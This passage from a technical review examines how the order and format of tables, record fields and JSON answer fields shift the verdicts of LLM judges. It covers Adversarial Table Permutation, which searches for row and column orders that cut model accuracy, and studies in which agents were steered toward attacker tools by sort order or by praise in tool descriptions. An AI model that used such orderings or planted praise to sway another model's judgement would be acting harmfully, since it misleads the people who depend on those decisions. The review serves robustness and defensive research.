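The researchers also changed the structure in four ways: reordering the rows, reordering the columns, swapping rows with columns, and adding empty rows. With the unchanged table, this gives 7 × 5 = 35 renderings of every question.

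None of the seven formats was consistently best across the 14 models. Changing the format moved a model's overall score by at most 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the structural changes moved it by about 0.03, sometimes up and sometimes down. Yet results on individual questions varied widely. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues measure this with a robustness score:

robustness = 1 − average over questions of (best score − worst score)

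where the best and worst scores come from the 35 renderings of the same question. The most robust model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a robustness of 0.70, so its best and worst renderings differed by 0.30 on an average question. The least robust, Mixtral-8x7B, had 0.49. If a task has only right and wrong answers, the average difference is the share of questions that a model gets right in some renderings and wrong in others. With 35 renderings, this is much stricter than a flip rate between two.

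The dataset closest to a judge's work is TabFact, where the model decides whether a table supports a statement. The gap between the best and worst formats on TabFact ranged from 3 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 9 for GPT-4o mini. These models date from 2024, and the *MMTU* results suggest that later reasoning models would vary less with format.

*MMTU* found a consistent loss from shuffling and *ToRR* did not, perhaps because the *ToRR* tables were shorter. They had to fit in a prompt along with worked examples, while many in *MMTU* ran to tens of thousands of tokens.

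Order can also affect which table a judge sees. Many systems first search a large collection for relevant tables by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. *Improving Robustness of Tabular Retrieval via Representational Stability* (2026) tested four embedding models on three datasets and found that how often the right table ranked first varied substantially with its format and the order of its rows and columns. In *Towards Platonic Representation for Table Reasoning*, Tchuitcheu, Lu and Dooms (2026) found that even minor reordering considerably shifted the embeddings that language models computed for a table's cells.

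### The worst possible order

Randomly shuffling a table shows how much an arbitrary order reduces performance on average. An attacker who can choose the order would look for the worst one. Dong and colleagues developed a method for finding that order, called Adversarial Table Permutation.

A table with n rows below its header and m columns has n! × m! possible orders to search. That is 144 for the four accounts above, about 1.6 billion for eight rows and eight columns, and about 130 billion for nine of each. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. The search also can't move gradually towards a bad order, because there is nothing halfway between two orders of a table.

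The method gets around this by making the problem continuous:

1. It replaces the quality of the answer with a quantity that changes smoothly. This is the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability:

   L = −Σₜ log p(aₜ | P T P′, question, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

Here T is the table, a₁, a₂ and so on are the tokens of the correct answer, and the matrices P and P′ reorder the rows and columns.

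2. It relaxes the two matrices. A permutation matrix has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. The method allows any non-negative entries, provided that each row and column adds up to 1. With two table rows, entries of 0.7 and 0.3 would fill the first place with a blend of 70% of one row and 30% of the other. No text can contain such a blend, but the model's numerical representation of the text can.

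3. It uses gradients, which show how a small change in each entry would affect the loss, to adjust the matrices and raise the loss. A penalty on blending pushes the entries back towards 0 and 1.

4. After 20 rounds, it replaces each matrix with the nearest true permutation, which gives an actual reordered table.

This takes about 10 seconds per question on one graphics processor, but it requires access to the model's internals. For commercial models, Dong and colleagues instead used an evolutionary search, which tries some orders, keeps the most harmful and combines them. The search uses 30 queries per question.

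They tested the orders on three sets of questions: WTQ and FeTaQA, which use Wikipedia tables, and TATQA, which uses financial reports. They left out questions that depended on order, such as those about the first row. Gemini 2.5 rated how well each answer matched the reference answer, from 0 to 1, without seeing the table. The last column of the table gives the gradient search for Llama and the evolutionary search for GPT-4o:

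| Model and dataset | Original order | One random order | Worst of 20 random orders | Order found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, WTQ | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TATQA | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, FeTaQA | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o, WTQ | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o, TATQA | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
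| GPT-4o, FeTaQA | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

On FeTaQA, GPT-4o's score fell by 0.04 under a random order and by 0.19 under the order found by search. An average loss can therefore greatly understate the damage an attacker could do. The attacker doesn't need to know the correct answer. A version of the method designed only to change the model's response was nearly as harmful, lowering Llama's score on WTQ to 0.26.

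On the first two datasets, by contrast, most of the drop in Llama's performance came from replacing the original order with a random one, and the worst of 20 random orders was hardly worse than a single random order. This suggests that the original order was unusually good. Llama may have remembered some tables in that order, since Ashury-Tahan and colleagues note that models have probably seen many Wikipedia tables in training. The original order may also have carried information. In a financial report, a subheading such as "Current assets" applies to the rows below it, so shuffling the rows can change what they mean. Filtering out questions about the first or last row would not remove this effect. A judge reading a new log with self-contained rows would have neither advantage to lose, so these figures may overstate the average harm from an arbitrary order.

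Some of the lost points may also reflect incomplete answers. In the one example that Dong and colleagues print in full, Llama had to say which sports competition had the largest average attendance. It answered correctly with the original table, but with the reordered one it started copying out the rows, miscopied some numbers, and stopped before naming a competition. The researchers also found that the model's attention to the cell with the correct answer fell to less than a quarter of its level with the original table.

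### Predictions from a single row

Some systems give the model one row at a time and ask it to predict a missing value, such as whether a borrower will default. This is close to what a judge does with a single record. Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues (2023), in *TabLLM*, were among the first to compare formats for this task systematically. They tried nine ways of writing a row, mainly with T0, a model with 11 billion parameters. One was a plain list of names and values. Another, the text template, turned each field into a short sentence:

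```
The age is 42. The education is Master. The gain is 594.
```

Without any training examples, the sentences worked better than the list, perhaps because they were more like the text T0 had learned from. The difference disappeared after fine-tuning on only eight examples. Attaching the wrong column names to the values lowered performance with up to 16 examples but made no difference with more, because the model had by then learned what each position meant.

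They also asked other language models to rewrite each row as natural prose. These rewrites did worse than the simple template, partly because the models left out some fields and made up others. For instance, GPT-3 added "this car is a good choice" to a description of a car. A model judging the car would then read GPT-3's added assessment as if it were part of the record.

Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt (2024), in *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling*, used the same kind of sentences on a much larger scale. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on rows from a collection of 4 million tables to make the prediction model TABULA-8B. To test whether column order mattered, they shuffled the columns in 32 randomly chosen prediction tasks. Accuracy dropped slightly, and the confidence intervals for the original and shuffled orders overlapped whether the model got 0, 8, 16 or 32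 examples. The researchers suspect the drop came from losing helpful orders that people had chosen, such as putting a stock's high and low prices next to each other.

Relational locality may explain why the loss was so small. In these sentences, every value has its column name beside it and only one row is in question, so the model doesn't have to count positions when the columns are shuffled. Training on millions of differently arranged tables may also have helped. But Gardner and colleagues compared only accuracy, not the flip rate.

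## The order and placement of fields in the material being judged

Language models sometimes reach a different verdict when the same facts about a person or a case appear in a different order. Very few experiments have changed only the order of a record's fields, so it is hard to say how often this happens. Most studies also reword the text, swap competing candidates or reveal the facts one at a time, so they provide only indirect evidence about field order. Conventional statistical methods largely avoid the problem. *Robustness is Important* (2025) points out that they either ignore the order of the variables by design or vary slightly because of randomness in training.

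### Changing only the order

Bounite and Iklassov (2026) ran the most direct test in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*. They studied judges that decide, before an AI agent acts, whether to allow the action, block it or ask the user. They wrote each of 98 proposed actions as a JSON object containing the policy, the conversation and the action. Each judge received each object with its fields in a standard order and in six to ten random orders, with the same content.

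For six of the seven judges, decisions depended on field order for 17% to 91% of the actions, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Chance explains little of this. When the six judges were given the same order repeatedly, their decisions varied for at most 4 of 97 actions. For the three steadiest judges, every change was between allowing an action and blocking it.

These percentages count an action if any two of its orders led to different decisions, so they are higher than a flip rate between two orders. When Bounite and Iklassov compared random orders in pairs, the six judges gave different decisions in 7–47% of the comparisons, against 0–2.8% for identical repeats. The least consistent judges were three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Size doesn't fully explain this, since two models with 27 billion parameters had figures of 17% and 65%.

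A policy and a conversation are much longer than the fields of the reported message, so a record of four short fields may well produce fewer flips.

In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) had open models admit or reject synthetic college applicants based on nine short attributes, such as grades, test scores and eligibility for a fee waiver. They randomly assigned each of 60 colleges one of three attribute orders and told the models in the prompt to ignore the order. In a statistical analysis of the log-odds of admission, attribute order accounted for a variance of 0.00 to 0.05, compared with 0.14 to 0.54 for the college. At a variance of 0.05, a shift of one standard deviation would raise an admission rate from 50% to about 55%.

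The effect is small, but it is an average, so it doesn't show how many individual decisions flipped. Three orders are also too few to estimate a variance well. The models' explanations do suggest that their priorities were stable across orders. In a sample of 200 explanations, nearly all discussed grades and test scores first, wherever these appeared in the profile.

*The Order Effect* (Guan, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell if two sentences mean the same thing, which can't depend on the order of the sentences. Swapping them lowered GPT-4o's F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, from 0.74 to 0.72, while GPT-4o mini's stayed at 0.67. Scores fell further when the models had to pick the better of two answers or the most relevant of several passages, but those tasks reorder competing candidates rather than facts about a single candidate. The researchers attribute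 the larger drops to longer inputs, which fits the results, although the tasks also differed in other ways. Like the admissions study, the paper reports overall scores, not how often individual judgments changed.

### Identical candidates

In 1946, the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people form a better impression of someone when a list of traits begins with the good ones. Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, adapted his experiment for three commercial models, using 200 pairs of job candidates. Both candidates in a pair had the same six adjectives, three positive and three negative, but one description began with the positive adjectives and the other with the negative ones. The models first chose between the two candidates side by side, then rated each from 1 to 5 in a separate prompt.

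| Outcome | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side: chose positive-first | 65.5% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Side by side: chose negative-first | 31% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Side by side: made no choice | 3.5% | 5% | 100% |
| Separately: rated positive-first higher | 9.5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Separately: rated negative-first higher | 23% | 59% | 17.5% |
| Separately: gave equal ratings | 67.5% | 39.5% | 77.5% |

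The side-by-side choices are weak evidence of a real preference, because a model that considers two candidates equal still has to name one. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that models often break such ties by always picking the same position, and that averaging over both positions measures their preferences more accurately.

The separate ratings are more informative because the models could give equal scores. When the scores differed, all three models tended to favour the candidate whose good qualities came last, the opposite of Asch's result. Hämäläinen did not repeat the prompts to measure random variation, but chance alone would not produce a split of 59% to 1.5%. The suggested cause is that models trained to predict the next word give more weight to recent text, but this is untested.

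Claude refused every side-by-side choice on the grounds that the candidates had the same characteristics in a different order. Yet it rated them differently in 22.5% of pairs when each appeared in its own prompt. Most judges are given one record per prompt, so they cannot detect that two records are equivalent.

### Choices between products and policies

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) varied the order of attributes when four models, each with and without reasoning, chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high, which for a drug were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Every choice involved a trade-off, since each option was better than the other on at least one attribute.

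The researchers used four fixed attribute orders and presented each problem in two of them. They also swapped which option was A and which was B, and sampled every prompt three times, giving 12 responses per problem (2 × 2 × 3). Two responses to the same problem agreed on the option 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The share of the disagreement that came from attribute order is unknown, because Freedman and Toni report a single average over all 66 pairs formed by the twelve responses. In 12 of these pairs the prompts were identical, in 18 they differed only in attribute order, in 18 only in the positions of A and B, and in 18 in both. Comparing the 18 pairs that differed only in attribute order with the 12 identical ones would isolate the effect of attribute order.

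Another of their results puts a rough limit on it. They fitted a formula that takes no account of attribute order:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ βf df

Here p is the probability of choosing option A, df is how much better A is on attribute f (from −2 to 2), and βf is the weight of that attribute. The formula predicted 80.4% of the choices on new problems. The ratings therefore determined most choices, and the remaining fifth or so depended on order, chance and everything else the formula omits.

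The models also named the attribute that was most important in their choice, and these answers agreed only 62% of the time. When the named attribute differed from the one with the most influence in the formula, removing the named attribute changed the choice in 36% of cases, while removing the formula's attribute changed it in 59%. Asking a judge for its main reason is therefore a poor way to find out whether field order influenced the verdict.

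### Resumes with the same qualifications

Real documents vary in wording and layout as well as order. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, measured the combined effect while keeping the candidate's qualifications fixed. They started from structured profiles instead of finished resumes. For each of 17 occupations in O\*NET, a US database of jobs and the skills they require, they created two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates. They then wrote each profile as a resume with bullet points and in four other versions:

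- a wordier one with redundant summaries
- one with paragraphs in place of bullet points
- one with the polished tone of AI-written text
- one with the kind of errors that arise when software extracts text from a file, including some local reordering

An automatic check rejected any version that lost a required fact, added a skill or revealed the candidate's level. It passed 505 of 510 resumes. Each system scored every resume separately, and the researchers then compared the scores of pairs of candidates for the same job. Validity is the share of pairs in which the stronger candidate got the higher score. The flip rate is the share of comparisons whose result changed when both resumes switched from the original to another version.

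| System | Validity | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.4% | 41.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.1% | 31.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.1% | 28.5% |
| BM25 (word matching) | 48.8% | 4.0% |
| TF-IDF (word matching) | 47.6% | 5.2% |

The systems whose scores changed least were among the least valid. BM25 and TF-IDF score a resume by the words it shares with the job's requirements. The rewrites kept most of those words, so the scores barely changed, but shared words are a crude measure of competence. Language models use more of the text, which probably helps them recognise stronger candidates but also lets tone and layout affect their scores.

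The flip rates overstate how often a winner became a loser. Chen and Xiao also count changes to or from a tie, and a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified candidates, where the slightest change in a score alters the result.

The study reports flip rates by version only for Qwen2.5-7B. The version with extraction errors had the highest flip rate, at 47.2%, followed by AI polish (40.4%), paragraphs (38.0%) and wordiness (25.2%). Only the extraction version deliberately reordered anything, but it also damaged the text, so the study gives no figure for reordering alone.

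### Facts that arrive one at a time

Studies of medical diagnosis report large order effects, partly because the model gets the evidence in steps and can answer before it has seen everything. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), reordering the earlier evidence changed between 29.0% and 52.9% of final outcomes, depending on the model. Among cases that had reached the same point with the same evidence, it changed between 6.2% and 20.6%, excluding one model with very few such cases.

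In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026), researchers told models to wait before answering, but the models answered immediately 75.0% of the time when laboratory results came early. When the same results came later, they answered immediately 13.9% of the time. A monitor that opens log files one by one could also stop before reading them all, unlike a judge that has the complete record in its prompt.

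### A decisive fact in prose or in a field

The same fact can also appear in the middle of a paragraph or in its own field. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, studied this with AI agents that choose tools from a public directory, where each provider describes its own tool. The agent had to choose between two tools. One had a description that contained praise, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool", but its limit was too low for the task. The other could do the job. In one example, the agent had to email 120 people. The praised tool allowed 3 recipients, and the other allowed 500.

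GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, picked the capable tool in 49% of trials when the limit and the praise appeared together in prose. The rate rose to 75% when each had its own field, and to 88% when the fields appeared without the praise.

It would be easy to conclude that the model reads numbers better in fields. But a comparison with prose that contained no praise points to another explanation:

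| Where the limit stood | Without praise | With praise |
|---|---|---|
| In prose | 84% | 49% |
| In a field | 88% | 75% |

Moving the limit into a field helped mainly by reducing the influence of the praise, and it made little difference when there was no praise. For the somewhat larger GPT-5.4-mini, moving the limit did not help, but removing the praise raised correct choices by 13 points. Wang chose these comparisons after seeing the data, and they cover only a few applications.

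The errors were concentrated in tasks that required more than reading one number. To handle a 300 MB file, the agent had to choose between limits of 5 MB and 2 GB. GPT-5.4-nano got this right in 28% of trials with prose and praise, and in 70% with fields alone. When the restriction was a region or a language, both models chose correctly every time in every format.

The reported message raises a similar problem because the sender writes part of the record. A scammer can write "This is my verified account" in the message. Keeping `sender_verified: false` in a separate field may help a judge resist that claim, but the results for GPT-5.4-mini suggest that separation won't always be enough.

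### The same record under another heading

A field's label can also determine how much weight its value gets. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) had judges check answers that cited internet standards, some of them outdated because a newer document had replaced them. The judges got the titles, dates and summaries of both documents and, in most conditions, one line from a record of replacements. With a correct record, they caught at least 47 of 48 outdated citations.

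The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated documents as still in force. They presented this incomplete record in four ways. The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations each judge caught:

| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labelled an unverified note | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
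|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Adding one line made Gemini miss 22 errors that it had caught from the documents alone. The more cautious wording, "no replacement recorded", was literally true but recovered few of them. The label and the warning led every judge except Gemma to catch most of its missed errors again.

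These presentations differ in content as well as form. A warning adds information, and a judge has good reason to trust an unverified note less, so a new verdict may be justified. However, the judges did not seem to weigh the record against the documents more carefully. Shah and colleagues also included 48 documents that a newer document had updated but not replaced, which the record correctly listed as in force. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged none of these under the plain "in force" line, 10 under the unverified note, 8 with the warning and 8 with no record. With the note or the warning, it appears to have gone back to judging from the documents alone.

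### When order carries information

People often list what matters most first. An applicant may begin with their strongest skill, and a patient with the symptom that worries them most. Giving the first item more weight may then be correct, and sorting the items alphabetically would remove useful information. If software chose the order, the extra weight would be a mistake. A list ordered by a person can look identical to one ordered by software, so the judge needs information about where the order came from.

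A record can contain both meaningful and arbitrary order. In a medical history, a later visit may follow from an earlier diagnosis, but the order of the diagnosis codes within one visit is arbitrary. *Memorize and Rank* (2025) therefore shuffled the codes within each visit when training a model, but kept the visits in sequence.

Order can also reveal information that the judge should not have. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) tested whether models could choose the right label from a shortlist. For two of its datasets, an image classifier had ranked the shortlist by its confidence. That order would have given away the answer, so the study shuffled the labels.

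Even a sorting rule that seems neutral can produce an informative order. In another experiment by Bounite and Iklassov, agents chose from a list that included an attacker's tool. The names of the attackers' tools all began with a capital letter, while those of the harmless tools were in lower case. Standard computer sorting puts capitals first, so an alphabetical list always began with the attacker's tool. This order raised the attacks' success rate by 6.5 to 18.8 points for three of the seven agents, compared with the reverse order.

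Bounite and Iklassov recommend deciding before a test whether order is part of what it measures. A tool's position is part of the attack if an attacker can choose it. But if the order has no intended meaning, a verdict that depends on it is unreliable. When a ranking matters, a record can include it in a field such as `applicant_rank: 1`, which keeps its meaning even if software later reorders the data.

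## The order of fields in the judge's answer

A judge often has to give a reason with its verdict so that people can check its decisions. Its answer to the reported message might have two fields, `reason` and `verdict`. A program can read the fields in either order, but their order changes the computation the model does. Putting the reason first can change a judge's scores considerably, though it doesn't always make them more accurate. The software between the developer and the model can reverse the order without anyone noticing.

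### Two different computations

Suppose the judge writes the reason first:

```
{"reason": "The account is 12 days old and has three earlier reports.",
 "verdict": "scam"}
```

By the time the model reaches the verdict, the reason is part of its input, including the facts it has picked out. Now suppose the verdict comes first:

```
{"verdict": "legitimate",
 "reason": "The message is a friendly greeting and contains no link."}
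```

When the verdict comes before the reason, the model chooses the verdict from the record alone. It then writes the reason with the verdict, "legitimate", already in its input, so it tends to produce a reason that supports that verdict.

For a record x, a reason r and a verdict v, the probability of the whole answer is:

reason first: p(r | x) × p(v | x, r)

verdict first: p(v | x) × p(r | x, v)

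For a consistent model these products would be equal, and "scam" would be equally likely in both orders. But a language model computes each factor separately, so the products can differ. Suppose that when the model writes its reason first, the reason mentions the earlier reports 70% of the time, and the model then answers "scam" with a probability of 90%. The other 30% of the time the reason mentions only the friendly wording, and the probability is 20%. The overall probability of "scam" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%. To reach the same probability when the verdict comes first, the model would have to account for all the reasons it might write before writing any of them. If it gives "scam" a probability of only 40% in that order, it will usually answer "legitimate".

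The reason doesn't always fit the verdict before it. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. With its hidden reasoning off, the model answered correctly in all 100 trials under a short prompt that made it work through the situation first. Under a longer prompt from an interview-coaching product, with instructions such as "Lead with specifics", it was right in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

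In a related test, one response began with "Short answer: Walk", then said that the car has to be there, and ended by recommending driving. Software that stored only the opening answer would have recorded the wrong answer. The two prompts also differed in length and content, so order may not explain the whole drop.

### Shifted scores

Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, compared the two orders on four OpenAI models from 2023. The models rated 25 sets of AI-generated dialogues, each with at least one problem such as repetition or a contradiction. The scale ran from 1 for no issues to 10 for severe problems, so a higher score is harsher. The researchers varied the instruction about the output and ran each version 10 times per set. These are the mean scores of three of the models when the instruction specified JSON:

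| Model | Score only | Score, then reasons | Reasons, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| gpt-4-0613 | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| gpt-4-1106 | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |

In the table, gpt-4-0613 shifted the most, averaging 5.34 with reasons first and 3.26 with the score first, even though it gave similar reasons in both orders. Its score-first average was close to its 3.13 average without reasons. This is expected, because reasons written after a score can't affect it.

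The results for gpt-4-1106 fit less well. Its scores were slightly lower with reasons first, and they rose from 6.74 to 7.69 when it had to add reasons after the score. Reasons written after the score can't have caused that rise, but the instruction to "point out the issues" may have.

The prompt also contained special rules, including one to weigh the number of issues more heavily than their impact. When the researchers removed these rules for one set of dialogues, most scores fell and the differences between the output instructions shrank. Listing the issues first may have helped the models apply the rule about the number of issues.

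Chen and colleagues did not compare the scores with human ratings, so it is unclear whether the harsher scores are more accurate. They are plausible because all the dialogue sets had problems, but a judge can also be too harsh. The effect of the shift depends on how the scores are used. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. But a service that uses gpt-4-0613 and rejects anything above 4 would accept the average set when the score comes first and reject it when the reasons come first.

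### Accuracy

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) found in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* that their judge agreed more closely with human raters when it gave the score before the explanation. The judge, the open model OLMo2-32B, rated short texts from 0 to 2 on questions such as whether a certain concept was present. The researchers adapted prompts from earlier work that put the explanation first, and reversed the order.

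With the score first, agreement was 0.78 for the presence of a concept, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for whether a text followed its instruction, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers give no figures for the original order, so the size of the improvement is unknown. They also served as the human raters.

Putting the score first also saved money, because the model could stop after writing it. This cut each judgment from about 150 tokens to 10, in a project that needed hundreds of thousands of judgments. Accuracy did not suffer, perhaps because deciding whether a sentence is about carrots takes little reasoning, so an explanation adds little and could introduce mistakes.

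The blog post *Does Field Ordering Affect Model Performance?* describes a small test in which four OpenAI models identified the style of a painting. Each model's accuracy differed by less than 2 percentage points between giving the reasoning first and giving the answer first. In a harder version, the model had to add 2 to the style's number and pick a string of that length from a list. GPT-4.1-mini got 10.2% right with the reasoning first and 3.9% with the answer first, while the order again changed the other models' accuracy by less than 2 points. All the models did so badly on the harder version that there was little room for a difference to appear.

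*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges that wrote an explanation before the verdict with judges that gave only a verdict. This is close to comparing explanation-first with verdict-first answers, because an explanation written after the verdict can't affect it. On easier items, removing the explanation generally made judges less consistent. On harder items, weaker models often got much worse, while a few of the strongest stayed about the same or improved slightly.

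A judge that answers in free text may also commit to an answer too early. *The Format Tax* (2026), a study of how requiring a format affects accuracy, found two models that did 4–13% better on logic puzzles when they had to give a structured answer. In free text, they often started with a table and filled it in before working through the clues. A separate JSON field for reasoning prevented this.

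### Verdicts from an undecided judge

An early verdict can be heavily biased even when it is no less accurate. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, had five small open models compare pairs of responses and name the better one with a single character, such as X or Y. They obtained each verdict in two ways:

- **Forced.** They took whichever of the two characters had the higher score as the first token, even if the model would have started with something else. Constrained decoding does the same when it allows only a verdict at the start.
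- **Generated.** They let the model write up to 500 tokens, or 1,500 on a second attempt, and took the verdict from the text.

The researchers showed every pair of responses in both orders to measure position bias, a tendency to favour an option because of its position in the prompt. On a set of difficult technical questions, the three Qwen3 models would not have started their answers with a verdict for 12–49% of the pairs. Across 924 such pairs, swapping the responses changed 89.7% of the forced verdicts and 47.5% of the generated ones.

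When swapping the order of the responses changes the verdict, the judge has chosen the same position both times. Among the forced verdicts that changed, the judge chose the first position in 827 of 829 cases. A forced verdict from an undecided judge therefore depended mostly on which response came first.

The bias barely affected accuracy, which differed by less than 1 point between the two methods in seven of the ten combinations of model, test and answer characters. The difference was small because the models were close to guessing on these pairs with either method. The evidence for the bias comes from three small models in one family, with hidden reasoning turned off.

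A judge that starts with a verdict may still end with the opposite one, for example by opening with X and then explaining why response Y was better. Among pairs where the models started with a verdict, this happened in 0–5.5% of cases, depending on the model.

A JSON schema with `verdict` as its first field would probably have a similar effect, because the mask permits only the verdict labels after that key. But a schema can also put the explanation first. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) did this with judges that had to choose between A, B and a tie. For one judge, the share of answers without a readable verdict fell from about 24% in plain text to about zero. But with this order, an answer that reaches its token limit during the explanation still contains no verdict.

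### A test with diffusion models

If answering first does harm because models write from left to right, it should do less harm when a model can fill in its answer in another order. Masked diffusion language models can do this. They start with every token in the answer blank and predict them all at once. They keep the predictions with the highest confidence, blank out the rest and repeat. The model can therefore settle the first word of the answer after all the others.

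Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, compared the diffusion model LLaDA-8B with Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model. In each of 1,000 problems, the model had to find three or four numbers in a long passage and put them into a formula such as (X + Y) × Z. The prompt required either the reasoning or the answer first. In one version of the experiment, the researchers also forced LLaDA to fill in its tokens from left to right:

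| Model | Reasoning first | Answer first | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8% | 29.4% | 62.4 |
| LLaDA, most confident tokens first | 69.0% | 57.3% | 11.7 |
| LLaDA, left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% | 16.8 |

LLaDA lost far less than Qwen when the answer came first, as the explanation predicts. But forcing LLaDA to write from left to right raised its loss by only about 5 points. Most of the gap between the two models must therefore have another cause, such as their training. On school maths problems, Dream-7B, a diffusion model derived from a left-to-right one, had losses between those of LLaDA and Qwen, which also suggests that training matters.

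The order in which LLaDA settled its tokens supports the explanation more directly. Of the 256 steps it had for each problem, it took about 10 to settle the answer when the formula was a simple sum, and about 63 when the formula was (X + Y) × Z. The delay let it find the numbers before settling the answer. The advantage weakened when the answer was about as easy as the reasoning leading up to it, because the model then tended to settle the answer early.

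Yu and colleagues tested arithmetic, not judging. A diffusion model might settle on a one-word verdict early, since it could assign a high probability to "legitimate" before it fills in the reason.

### Models with hidden reasoning

A reasoning model writes its hidden reasoning before either field, so the verdict can draw on it in both orders. If h is the hidden reasoning, the verdict in a verdict-first answer comes from p(v | x, h) instead of p(v | x). The schema doesn't have to constrain the hidden reasoning. Anthropic, for example, applies it only to the final answer. If the hidden reasoning has settled the verdict, the order of the visible fields should make little difference. The order could still matter if the hidden reasoning is very short or doesn't settle the verdict.

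None of the direct comparisons of the two orders above used hidden reasoning. The closest evidence comes from Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*. Models sorted 48 short workplace messages by the structure of their argument, such as a conclusion followed by a reason. The four labels were made-up words, so the models had to rely on definitions in the schema. Lin then added a required reasoning field before the label:

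| Model | Hidden reasoning | Label only | Reasoning field, then label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | none | 77.1% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | none | 80.0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | none | 53.8% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none | 82.9% | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | medium | 81.7% | 99.2% |

The reason field helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 even with hidden reasoning on, so hidden reasoning doesn't always make a visible reason redundant. Hidden reasoning alone had not improved this model's score, perhaps because the model used very little of it on such short messages. GPT-5.4 reached 100% with medium hidden reasoning and no reason field. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored at least 97.9% without the field, so it could hardly have improved their scores.

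Lin compared answers with and without a reasoning field, but did not test the same field after the label. Reasoning written there should not have helped, because the model would already have generated the label. But adding a field also changes the schema that the model reads, so part of the gain could come from that change.

### How software sets the order

Developers often specify the order of the answer's fields in a schema, but the provider's software may not follow that order. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have used three different rules for ordering fields.

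OpenAI's API outputs keys in the same order as the schema. Google announced the same rule for Gemini 2.5 and later models in November 2025 (*Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*). Before that, developers had found that the Gemini API sorted keys alphabetically by default.

In *Output order in structured outputs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one developer put `reasoning` before `primary_categories` in a schema so that the model would reason before it chose. When the developer streamed the answer, the categories arrived first. Renaming `reasoning` to `explanation` solved the problem because the fields came out in alphabetical order. Others added prefixes such as `a_` and `b_` to their keys. According to one reply, an instruction in the prompt would not change the order.

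Google's change could have reversed the order of a judge's answer. If a schema listed `score` before `reason`, the judge would have written the reason first under the alphabetical rule and the score first once the API followed the schema. A judge that responded to this like gpt-4-0613 would have become more lenient, even though nobody had edited its prompt or schema.

Google's announcement also includes a spam filter example in which the answer takes one of two forms. The form for spam has the fields `reason` and `spam_type`, and the form for other messages has `summary` and `is_safe`. The model has to choose a form before it can write the reason, so by the time it has written the key `reason`, it has already classified the message as spam, even though the reason seems to come before the decision. A separate reason field before the choice of form would let the model write its reason before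 classifying the message.

Anthropic puts required fields before optional ones, and keeps to the order of the schema within each group. Suppose a developer writes this schema for the reported message:

```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "reason": {"type": "string"},
   "verdict": {"type": "string", "enum": ["scam", "legitimate"]}},
 "required": ["verdict"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
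```

The developer has listed the reason first, but has marked only the verdict as required because the messaging service can act without a reason. The model then produces its answer as follows:

1. Anthropic's rule moves `verdict`, the required field, in front of `reason`.
2. After the opening brace, constrained decoding permits only the key `verdict`, and after that only "scam" or "legitimate".
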